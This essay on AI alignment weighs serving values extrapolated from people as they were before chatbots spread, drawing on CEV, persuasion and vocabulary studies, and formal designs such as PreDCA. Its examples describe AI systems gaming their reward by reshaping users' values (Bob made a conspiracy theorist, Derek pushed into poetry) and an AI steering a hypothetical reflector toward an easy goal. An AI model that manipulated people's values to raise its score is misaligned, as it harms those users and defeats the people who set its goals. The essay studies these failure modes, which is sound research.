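# Extrapolating idealized values from a population as it was before widespread AI use

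## Why start from people as they were before AI

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on human values. Much of it treats those values as fixed, and aims to find out what people want and then build a system that pursues it. But people's values change, and now that chatbots are widely used, AI systems cause some of that change. This makes it unclear whose values a system should serve, and from what time. One proposal is to start from people as they were before AI was widely used and work out what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better and reflected for longer. The AI would then act on the answer.

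The proposal needs a date, called the anchor date. The anchor population is the people as they were on that date. If the date is recent, most of them are still alive, so the anchor population is largely the same people as today's population, at an earlier point in their lives.

No published work seems to defend the whole proposal. The idea of extrapolating idealized values goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay on what a superintelligent AI should aim for. The worry that AI systems change the preferences they serve comes mostly from more recent machine-learning research. People have combined the two ideas in online discussions, but usually in passing, so anyone who wants to judge the proposal has to gather the arguments from separate sources.

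### How an AI can shape the values it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step, an AI system chooses whether to show conspiracy content to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob normally hates the content and scores it at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. If the system stops showing it, he returns to his original views.

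Now suppose the designers tell the system to maximize the score Bob himself gives at each step, a rule that seems to respect his judgment. The first dose loses 100 points, the second recovers them, and from the third on the system is ahead. For any run longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The system can do this without lying to him or having any aim besides his satisfaction.

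The numbers alone also aren't enough to determine which Bob is right. Ordinary Bob never wants the content and the other Bob always does, so no policy is best according to both. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can be paired with a different story in which the influence looks welcome. Anyone who sides with ordinary Bob therefore needs a reason beyond the numbers. An anchor date provides one, because ordinary Bob is Bob as he was before the system influenced him.

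Real systems come close to this. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are scored by the user's state of mind at the time of the click. Chatbot developers commonly have people compare finished answers, then train the system on their choices. Carroll and colleagues liken that to a rule that counts only the person's view at the end. They think it leaves even more room for influence, because it ignores what the person wanted beforehand.

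Bob is a simplified example, but experiments have found that writing with an opinionated language model shifts people's views on policy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the worry from one person to a society. It describes humanity's broadest goals as the result of billions of people arguing, persuading and imitating one another, with no institution in charge. For most of history, this happened through conversation, gossip, the press, trade and slow-moving institutions. Recommender systems and generative models now affect which ideas reach people through these channels. A filter that favours engagement could shift those goals in a direction nobody chose, even if no AI seized control.

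*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, simulates the circle in a population of 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. The assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, the user drifts toward that estimate, and the user relies on the assistant more when the two match more closely. When conditions change abruptly, a user and an assistant who match each other go on matching, so use stays high even though the values of both no longer fit the new conditions. In one run with an extreme shock, a population under a weak pull from its assistants recovered quickly, while a population under a strong pull stayed stuck and went on using them. The modellers chose the strength of the pull, so the simulation shows that the circle could hold a population in place, but not how strongly real assistants do so.

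### Idealization, and Fred's two boxes

Another reason to distrust people's current wishes, which predates chatbots, is that people are often wrong about what they want. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, restates this concern, saying that people may be confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive, and that an AI that simply acted on their wishes would inherit these flaws.

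In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond and guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To work it out, one imagines a Fred who differs from the real one only in knowing where the diamond is, and asks what that Fred would choose.

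Idealization is the same move with bigger corrections. In Yudkowsky's wording, our volition is what we would wish if we satisfied four conditions:

- We "knew more". This is the case of the boxes.
- We "thought faster". Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, with another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.
- We "were more the people we wished we were". Fred wants to kill Steve and claims to be protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. The Fred he hopes to become would be horrified at the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
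- We "had grown up farther together". People form their views in company, so it would be a mistake to imagine each of them developing alone in a padded cell.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the proposal that an AI act on what humanity's idealized wishes agree on. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a faint, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives an example in which nearly everyone, idealized, might want not to be turned into paperclips, while idealized people might still disagree about pizza toppings. Under CEV, the AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

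The extrapolation base is the set of people whose values go into the process. Yudkowsky starts from humanity's billions "as they exist today", and Arbital uses everyone now living, partly because that is a simple cutoff that everyone with a say could accept. An anchor population is a different extrapolation base for the same procedure.

Yudkowsky was wary of how far the extrapolation could go. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, different possible Freds would give different answers, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them as himself. Yudkowsky adds that between human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. This check works only with people one can talk to, so it can't be used with Fred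 as he was some years ago. Neither Yudkowsky's essay nor Arbital's entry proposes building CEV quickly. The essay sets aside the technical questions, and the entry considers CEV far too hard a target for a first attempt at a superintelligent machine.

### Four targets

An AI could aim at people's current values, the anchor population's values, or an idealized version of either. A snapshot is a record or model of the anchor population's values at the anchor date, and freezing means serving the snapshot without idealizing it. AI influence is any change in people's values that AI systems cause, good or bad.

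| Target | Protects against | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Track present values | An AI that holds people to views they have given up | The circle: the AI can do better by changing the values it tracks |
| Freeze past values | AI influence on the target after the anchor date | The anchor population's mistakes, and any later change for the better |
| Idealize present people | Ignorance, haste and self-deception | AI influence that is already in people when the idealizing starts |
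| Idealize an anchor population | The same errors, and AI influence as well | People born after the date, and guesswork about minds that nobody can question any more |

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI designed to serve people's values as they were at a fixed time can still have a reason to influence those values, even though ignoring later changes would seem to remove any reason to cause them. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist on the day the designers record his values, the best policy for serving those values is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he drifts away. Asking him again periodically may not help, since the system will have kept his values in place. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his later self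 is miserable.

Tomašev and colleagues put a formula to the cost of holding people to their past. In their equations for a single user, conditions drift at a steady rate, and the user ends up trailing them by

(α + λ) / (λw) × the drift per step,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ the speed at which the assistant updates its picture of the user, and w the speed at which the user adapts to new conditions. Putting in the default settings of their simulations (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05) gives a lag worth 40 steps of drift, against 20 with no pull at all. Because λ sits in the denominator, the lag grows without limit as updating slows to nothing, and an assistant that never updates is a frozen snapshot. There is a catch in reading this as an argument against freezing. The model contains a best set of values for the conditions of the moment, and it scores people by their distance from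 it. Someone who thinks the new conditions are themselves the problem won't count the lag as a loss, and Tomašev and colleagues grant that resistance to social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

CEV idealizes present people. In 2004 this was the same as idealizing a pre-AI population, since everyone alive had grown up without chatbots, but the two now differ. Idealization should remove some AI influence on its own, since a person who knew more would drop a false belief they got from a chatbot. But AI could also influence the inputs to idealization, such as which arguments a person finds weighty or what sort of person they wish they were. Yudkowsky writes that the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", so if AI has changed that self, the extrapolation may arrive at different values.

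CEV has a partial defence against chatbot influence. Yudkowsky wanted the process to check whether Fred would want a given desire to count before counting it, so people could disown changes a chatbot had made to them. But they might not want to. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he wants to be one. I think the choice between the two idealizing targets depends mainly on how often reflection leads people to reject influence they shouldn't have accepted. If it does so reliably, the anchor date adds little. If it often doesn't, the date provides protection that nothing else in CEV does.

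However, the date removes good influence together with bad. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the user is much of the point of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. An anchor population has had none of these benefits, and gains them only if idealization happens to supply them. Carroll and colleagues also put CEV among the targets that privilege one set of values as the correct one, and object that somebody has to choose that set. Picking a date requires the same kind of moral judgement. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change and found a serious flaw in every one. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that the AI may do nothing at all.

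### What the proposal has to settle

The moral-progress objection to freezing values at a particular date is that doing so also freezes that date's moral mistakes. Arbital's entry imagines the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky points out that people alive when he wrote could remember black Americans having to ride at the back of the bus. He expects later generations to be equally appalled by some practices that now look harmless, and his candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay on handing the future over to a good process, calls for a process that leaves room for moral growth and doesn't make humanity's current errors permanent. A snapshot from just before chatbots spread would also contain moral errors, and the people in it would mostly not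 know which of their convictions were mistaken.

The proposal depends on the answers to three questions. One is whether idealizing the anchor population removes such mistakes or only produces better arguments for them. Another concerns people born after the anchor date. The extrapolation base leaves them out, even though they will live under whatever the AI does and will eventually make up all of humanity.

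Nobody fully recorded what everyone valued on the anchor date, so someone has to reconstruct it without using material from the AI era. A model of the anchor population trained on later writing could attribute to those people opinions they only formed afterwards, including some shaped by the AI influence that the date is meant to exclude.

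## Choosing the anchor date

The anchor date must come before AI had a substantial influence on people's values, but be recent enough that the anchor population still resembles the people the AI will serve. These conditions favour the latest date before substantial influence, because an earlier one would make the anchor population less like today's people without excluding any more AI influence. The choice therefore depends on when AI influence became substantial, and on what counts as substantial.

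### Experiments on opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences, set to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an effect of about the same size in the other direction.

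In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. Most participants didn't notice the slant. Even when the assistant argued against their own view, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about a fifth thought it had influenced them. Their posts also favoured the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument would have shifted them gradually. Idealization can correct a false belief more easily than an unnoticed leaning like this. But the researchers measured everything in one sitting of a few minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the shift lasted.

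More recent experiments have used stronger models and told them to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

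| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

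The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across all the persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the shift. People could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

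Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the same positions, 5 to 10 months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

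A lasting effect of two points is small, but it came from a single conversation, and many people now talk to a chatbot every day. Over a year of regular conversations, such effects could add up to a large change in someone's views. But they might not, because ordinary chatbots don't usually have instructions to push a position, and later conversations may shift the person's views in different directions. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, which a study of single conversations can't settle.

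### Opinions and values

People can change their position on a policy without changing their values. Someone might turn against a tax after hearing that it raises less money than they thought. Idealization would correct that opinion if the claim was false, but it would treat any change in the person's values as part of its starting point.

The persuasion experiments mostly measured positions on policy. The link between the number of claims and the size of the shift suggests that the AI worked largely by changing what people believed, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of arguments might itself impress people. They also cite earlier experiments in which chatbots changed people's moral stance, which is closer to a change in values. However, the longest follow-up they mention from earlier studies of chatbot persuasion was at two months.

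There is good evidence that AI can shift opinions in the short term, and some evidence that a small part of the shift lasts for months. None of these experiments shows a lasting change in values, but they couldn't easily have found one, because values form over years and an experiment can rarely keep a comparison group away from chatbots that long. The case for an anchor date therefore rests partly on precaution.

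### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Chatbots also influence people without trying to persuade them. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words unusually often, such as "delve", and these became more common in scientific abstracts and peer reviews soon after its release. This is weak evidence that people's own vocabulary changed, since a writer can paste in a chatbot's sentence, so unscripted speech is a better test. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used a classifier to pick out about 825,000 podcast episodes of spontaneous conversation. For each word, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT, then measured how far the word's use diverged from it afterwards.

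Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. The rise was a little over 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in the science and technology episodes. The researchers checked the timing by repeating the analysis as if the change had come earlier, and they found no shift in periods that ended before ChatGPT's release.

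Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. The fall began around the time that OpenAI made a newer model free and the public came to see "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Speakers may have dropped the word because they had learned where it came from, or because newer models used it less and people went on copying them. The first explanation better fits the drop below the old level, which copying alone wouldn't obviously cause. If so, this is a small case of people noticing an AI influence and rejecting it, but it required a word famous enough for people to joke about.

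Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the other one 23% of the time.

People's morals don't depend on which of two synonyms they use, but the results show that people adopt things from chatbots without anyone arguing for them, and that the effect can spread widely enough to appear in public speech within 18 months. The results also help in choosing the anchor date, because they place the start of this kind of influence after ChatGPT's release. They can't rule out earlier influence of other kinds, since the researchers looked only for words that ChatGPT favours.

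### How fast chatbots spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the weekly user figures OpenAI has published since. They rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and over 1 billion at the end of August 2026. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives the newest figure, more than 1.2 billion, in its account of an OpenAI press briefing on 2 December 2026. That is about one person in seven worldwide, by OpenAI's own count, which leaves out people who use only other chatbots.

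AI use varies widely by age. In the United States, 66% of adults under 30 had used a chatbot by February 2026, against 23% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026). The figure for all adults was 49%, up from 33% in 2024 according to Pew's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026), though the two figures are only roughly comparable because Pew changed its question. The age gap is wider in Czechia, where the national statistics office surveyed almost 5,800 people in spring 2026. More than 90% of those aged 16 to 24 used generative AI, against 17% of those over 65, according to Centrum.cz's *Češi ve velkém objevují umělou inteligenci* (2026). A year earlier, 4% of the older group had used it.

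Countries are harder to compare because surveys ask different questions. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey of six countries, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% in a year. Press Gazette (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide now use chatbots for news each week, and that the share is 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece but has stopped rising in the UK and the US.

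These numbers probably overstate how much chatbots have influenced values, because people use them for many things that have little to do with values. An OpenAI product lead quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* said that people at first used ChatGPT mostly for help with writing and coding, and turned to health, finance and everyday questions over the past year. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found in October that only 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Two in five of those, or about 3% of adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. But Jakesch and colleagues tested help with writing, and their participants' opinions changed even though they hadn't asked the AI for any.

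### The candidate dates

The simplest candidate is 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release. It excludes the influence of ChatGPT and later chatbots for everyone at once. Anyone can check the date, and no group gains by arguing over the details. Some influence from language models remains, since email programs already suggested ways to finish people's sentences, but those suggestions were shorter than chatbot replies, and people rarely held conversations with the programs.

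Anchoring to November 2022 already leaves out four years of other change. People who are now under 22 were still children then. The anchor population had barely thought about chatbots, and most of them had never considered AI companions or AI tutors, so an AI that served their values would have to use idealization to work out what they would have thought of these. Values from a single month may also reflect temporary circumstances, such as worry about prices or recovery from the pandemic. Using the few years up to November 2022 together would reduce this problem.

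A somewhat later date would capture another year or two of ordinary change in values. In November 2023, ChatGPT had about a twelfth of the users it has now, so someone who thinks that chatbots have had little effect on values could argue for the end of that year, or even for 2024. But by then ChatGPT's vocabulary was spreading into unscripted speech, and some survey answers may have come from chatbots. There is also no obvious cutoff after ChatGPT's release, because any later date requires deciding how much AI influence is too much, and people could disagree about that for a long time. Avoiding that argument seems worth losing a year of ordinary change.

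The stronger objection to November 2022 is that it is about a decade too late, if the aim is to find people whom AI hadn't yet influenced. Recommender systems, the AI systems that choose what people see on social media and video sites, spread in the 2010s. Many of them learn from clicks, so they have the same incentive to change people as the system in the example of Bob. Young people have spent a lot of time with them. In a 2025 survey reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, almost half of 18- to 24-year-olds named social media as their main source of news.

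Less is known about how much recommender systems have changed people's values. Jakesch and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, write that algorithms "may contribute to political polarization" by reinforcing divisive opinions, even when nobody designed them to shift opinions. This claim is cautious, and it concerns how far apart people's opinions are, not what people value. It is also hard to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having people's relatives, politicians and favourite celebrities on the same website. Different sites introduced ranking at different times, so no single release marks the start of its use.

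Moving the date back to around 2010 would have much larger drawbacks than moving it back to 2022. Everyone now under 34 was a child then or hadn't been born. The earlier date would also exclude everything else that changed people's views in those years, including events, laws and arguments that had nothing to do with algorithms. Whether to accept these losses depends on what one fears from AI. The 2022 date is acceptable to someone who mainly fears a machine that argues with people one at a time, because recommender systems mostly select things that other people made. Someone who fears any system that does better by changing its users should prefer 2010, since the click-driven feed is the clearest existing case. On present evidence, 2022 is easier to defend, because the measured effects of conversation are direct, while the evidence that feeds change values is weak and the drawbacks of the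 earlier date are certain.

There is little reason to choose a date before about 2000. A date of 1990 would exclude the web, and one of 1930 would exclude most television, but neither was trained on its users' behaviour to hold their attention, as recommender systems are. Anyone who also wants to exclude advertising and mass media is no longer making an argument about AI, and would have to explain why earlier rumours, sermons and newspapers were a better influence. Earlier dates also have greater drawbacks. In 1990, everyone now under 54 was a child or not yet born, and the further back the date goes, the closer the anchor population comes to Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer.

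Ecologists have a related problem when they choose a baseline year. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Pauly (1995) named this problem in how fisheries scientists judged fish stocks. He later explained in The Solutions Journal that each generation measures change against the world it first sees and ignores earlier baselines. A gradual loss can then go unnoticed, because nobody compares the present with a time before the loss began. An anchor date that people kept updating could hide changes in the same way. If a society moved the date forward every ten years to keep the anchor population familiar, it would count the previous decade's AI influence as normal each time. A fixed date prevents this. But a fall in the number of fish is a loss on almost any view, while a change in people's values might be an improvement, so a fixed baseline needs more defence in ethics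 than in ecology.

The drawbacks of a fixed date also grow with time. By 2050, the day before ChatGPT's release will be as far away as 1998 is now. The argument that the 2022 date has few drawbacks therefore supports using it soon, or at least recording the values people held then while they still remember them.

### One date for everyone, or several

A single date applies to everyone, but AI reached people at very different times. For an American in her twenties who has used chatbots since early 2023, the 2022 date removes several years of possible influence. For a retired Czech who has never used one, it discards four years of experience and removes very little AI influence. A 2010 date would suit him even less. Only 40% of Czechs over 75 use the internet, so recommender systems and chatbots have had no direct influence on many of them. For those people, the earlier date would discard 16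 years of experience without removing any direct influence from AI.

A separate date for each country wouldn't help much, because the biggest gaps in AI use are within countries. In Czechia, the youngest and oldest adults differ by more than 70 percentage points, so any national date would be too late for the youngest and too early for the oldest.

Each person could have their own date, such as the day before they first used a chatbot. This keeps as much of everyone's own development as possible and seems fairer to people who avoided AI. One serious problem is that AI influences non-users too. They listen to podcasts whose hosts have picked up ChatGPT's vocabulary, and they read posts written with an assistant. Jakesch and colleagues pointed out that a model can influence what its users write, which other people then read. Someone who has never used a chatbot may also have a sister who asks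 one for advice every day and passes it on.

Personal dates would also skew the extrapolation base, because people who don't use chatbots differ from those who do. In Pew's survey, 83% of American non-users gave lack of interest as a reason and 76% didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. Non-users are also older on average. They would be included as they are today, while most younger people would be included as they were in 2023 or 2024. Only non-users would know about the latest events, and people who now use chatbots couldn't challenge their views on anything recent, including AI.

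Using a separate date for each person, just before they first used AI, would combine people from different years into a population that never existed. CEV is based on what people would want if they had grown up farther together, which is hard to imagine for a group whose members know about different events. Someone would also have to find out when each of several billion people first used a chatbot, which many of them couldn't say. A common date avoids these problems but discards several years of change in the views of people who never used AI.

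## Formal designs that read values from before the AI existed

An anchor date protects people's values from AI influence only if the AI's goal depends on that date in a way the AI can't undo. An AI whose goal is to please Bob can gain by changing him, but one whose goal is to give him what he wanted on 29 November 2022 can't change what he wanted that day. Several researchers have worked out goals that depend on facts from before the AI existed. None of them set out to recover the values of a whole pre-AI population, and each design would need changes to do so.

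### PreDCA

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) in 2022. Under this design, the AI has to use its own picture of the physical world, as it was before anyone switched the AI on, to work out who its users are and what they want.

Ordinary designs for learning agents can't read values from before the AI existed, because they describe the world only in terms of what the agent observes and does. In Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview, Kosoy points out that for such an agent, the time before it existed isn't defined. She also notes that if someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, the agent might suspect that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black, because this is a simple idea in terms of its own observations. A physicist would find the idea bizarre, since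 physics has no special rule for one camera.

Her alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has the AI describe the universe from the outside, as physics does, and then search that description for the place where its own code is running. ("Infra-Bayesian" refers to how it handles uncertainty: it works with a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the plan that does best in the worst case.) An AI that can find its own program in the universe can look for other programs too, including the ones that produce people's behaviour. PreDCA uses this ability in five steps:

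1. The AI infers which programs the universe was running before the switch-on. The test is whether the world would look different if a program gave a different result. A pocket calculator that shows 56 for 7 × 8 would show 57 if its multiplication program gave 57, so the universe is running that program.
2. It picks out the programs that behave as agents, meaning that they act as if they were pursuing a goal.
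3. It keeps the precursors, which are the agents that could have stopped the AI from ever running by acting differently. The engineer who switched it on is the obvious case.
4. It sorts the precursors into humans, animals, earlier AIs and anything else. If one of its theories of the universe contains a precursor that is clearly none of the first three, such as an alien running the AI's whole world as a simulation, it throws that theory out.
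5. It works out what the human precursors want and helps them get it, combining their goals if there is more than one.

Steps 2 and 5 depend on a formula for how well an agent pursues a goal:

g(G|U) = −log Pr( U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*) ), with π drawn at random from ξ

G is the agent, such as a person, and U is a candidate utility function, which scores how good an outcome is. A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation, and G\* is the policy the agent follows. ⌈G⌉ is the agent's boundary, where information comes in and actions go out. ξ is a distribution over policies. The probability is the chance that a random policy, put in the agent's place, would do at least as well by U as the agent does. The negative logarithm turns a small chance into a high score. In base 2, if one random policy in 1,024 would do at least as well, the agent scores 10 bits.

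Almost any behaviour looks highly intelligent if the goal is to behave in exactly that way, so the formula needs a penalty for contrived goals. PreDCA gives each candidate goal U a probability proportional to 2^(g(G|U) − K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U, so each extra bit of complexity cancels one bit of fit, g(G|U).

Suppose a shopper picks four products in a row in a shop that sells 16, four of which are red, and every pick is red. If a random policy is equally likely to pick any product each time, and the complexities are as in this table, the scores come out as follows:

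| Candidate goal | Chance that random picks do as well | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any products will do | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Get red products | 1 in 256 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Get exactly these four, in this order | 1 in 65,536 | 16 | 20 | −4 |

The AI concludes that the shopper probably wants red products. The exact list fits the behaviour better, but it is so complicated that the red-products goal is 128 times as probable.

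This could go wrong after many more purchases. Each one adds 4 bits of fit to a goal that matches the shopper's behaviour exactly, but only 2 bits to "get red products". A full description of the shopper's brain also matches the behaviour exactly, and its length doesn't grow with the number of purchases. Eventually the most probable goal would be "do whatever this brain does", which doesn't explain what the shopper wants. The problem disappears if ξ favours policies with short descriptions. The brain's own policy would then come up by chance often enough that no goal could gain more bits of fit than it takes to describe the brain, so the copying goal would never become the most probable. The inferred values therefore depend on the choice of ξ, a technical decision that has little to do with ethics.

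### What PreDCA protects

If an AI built this way turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, its goal would stay the same, because the goal comes from the program that was running in Bob before the AI was switched on. Kosoy argues that this would hold even if the AI took people apart, since nothing it does now affects which programs were running then. The AI also has no reason to fool itself about the past, because it succeeds only by serving what Bob really wanted. However, someone else might destroy or fake the evidence it relies on.

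Even with the goal protected, an AI may find that changing Bob is the best way to serve his past wishes, as Derek's assistant did when it pushed him into poetry. Whether the AI leaves Bob alone depends on how much the earlier Bob wanted that, and on whether the AI could infer this from his behaviour.

PreDCA also uses the wrong date for this proposal. It reads people's goals up to the moment someone switches on this particular AI. If that happened in 2030, the engineers whose goals it read would have lived with chatbots for seven years or more. Step 4 prevents the new AI from serving earlier AIs, but does not remove their influence on the engineers.

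The design idealizes people's values somewhat, because its penalty on complexity separates their goals from their mistakes in pursuing them. "Fred wants valuable things" should explain a lifetime of his choices better than a list of the boxes he asked for, including the wrong ones. But the design doesn't extrapolate Fred toward the person he wished he was. If he has spent years acting on his hatred of Steve, the formula counts those years as evidence of what he wants.

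### Who counts as a precursor

An anchor population should include nearly everyone alive on the anchor date, but the precursor test wasn't designed to select such a group. It selects anyone who could have prevented the switch-on by following some policy, so the result depends on how far-fetched a policy can be. Taken literally, the test might include a farmer in Peru, because some sequence of keystrokes on his phone would have sabotaged the laboratory, or a medieval peasant who could have killed an engineer's ancestor. Kosoy herself mentions that the AI might assist any human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids. If the test allows only policies a person might realistically have followed, it covers the developers, their managers and a few officials, and leaves out most of the anchor population.

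Kosoy later proposed identifying which precursor is the AI's user by measuring how much information passes between each precursor and the AI. A user sees everything the AI displays, and the AI soon receives what the user types, so the user is roughly the precursor for which influence travels back and forth between it and the AI fastest. She still required the user to be a precursor, since otherwise the AI could create a new agent and make that its user.

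Another of Kosoy's revisions fixes a flaw in the precursor test. The test breaks down if the AI's theory of the universe already implies that the engineer will switch it on, because supposing that she doesn't contradicts the theory. Kosoy instead applies the test to slightly vaguer versions of the theory that leave the engineer's choice open. Kosoy also suggested that step 4 might not need to filter out hostile theories if an AI and a user with access to the same evidence always end up with compatible beliefs, but this is a conjecture.

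These revisions help the AI find one user, but finding an anchor population requires a rule that specifies a date. The AI could select every human agent whose program the universe was running on 29 November 2022, whether or not that person could have prevented anything. This would preserve the protection against newly created users, because the AI can't add anyone to a past date. It would also exclude the influence of earlier AIs. The AI would still need a classifier to tell which programs are people, and Kosoy writes that she has no concrete plan for building one. It would also have to combine the goals of eight billion people instead of a few.

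Kosoy lists another weakness that an early date makes worse. Once the AI is confident that it has found the right people and their goals, it defers to them only as far as those goals require. With a 2022 anchor, an objection raised in 2040 could change the AI's plans only if the goals of 2022 gave weight to such objections.

### Christiano's hypothetical person

PreDCA infers what people were already pursuing. Another approach has a person from the past work out what is good and gives the AI that person's conclusion as its goal. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions,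 though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, describes the mechanism. The designers make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which the model spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever the model comes up with. This defines the goal without computing it, much as "the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰" defines a number that nobody can count up to, so the AI's task includes estimating the answer.

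The brain model could come from brain scans. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of Christiano's proposal, describes a version in which the definition searches for a program that explains a set of neuroimaging data. Nothing the AI does after the data are collected changes them. With a good enough scan from before November 2022, the person doing the reflecting would be a member of the anchor population.

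The AI wouldn't have to run centuries of thought to get started. Supporters in the discussion argue that people can already predict some things about the result, such as that it won't favour torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people could too. One critic responds with a case where the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the scans, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the data in practice, and an instruction to search for data that match it. The goal is mathematically the same. People would still expect it to rule out torture because they know the scans came from a human being, but the AI couldn't work that out from the definition alone. It needs to know where the data came from and treat this as evidence about its goal, so a precise definition doesn't remove the need for ordinary knowledge about people.

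#### Whether the AI could influence the person

The hypothetical person exists inside a calculation that starts from fixed data, so the AI can't send them a message. But if the person thinks carefully about how the AI would respond to each possible goal before choosing one for it, the AI's way of responding can still influence the choice. An AI that understood this might settle on responses that led the person to choose a goal that was easy to achieve. A participant in the discussion considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

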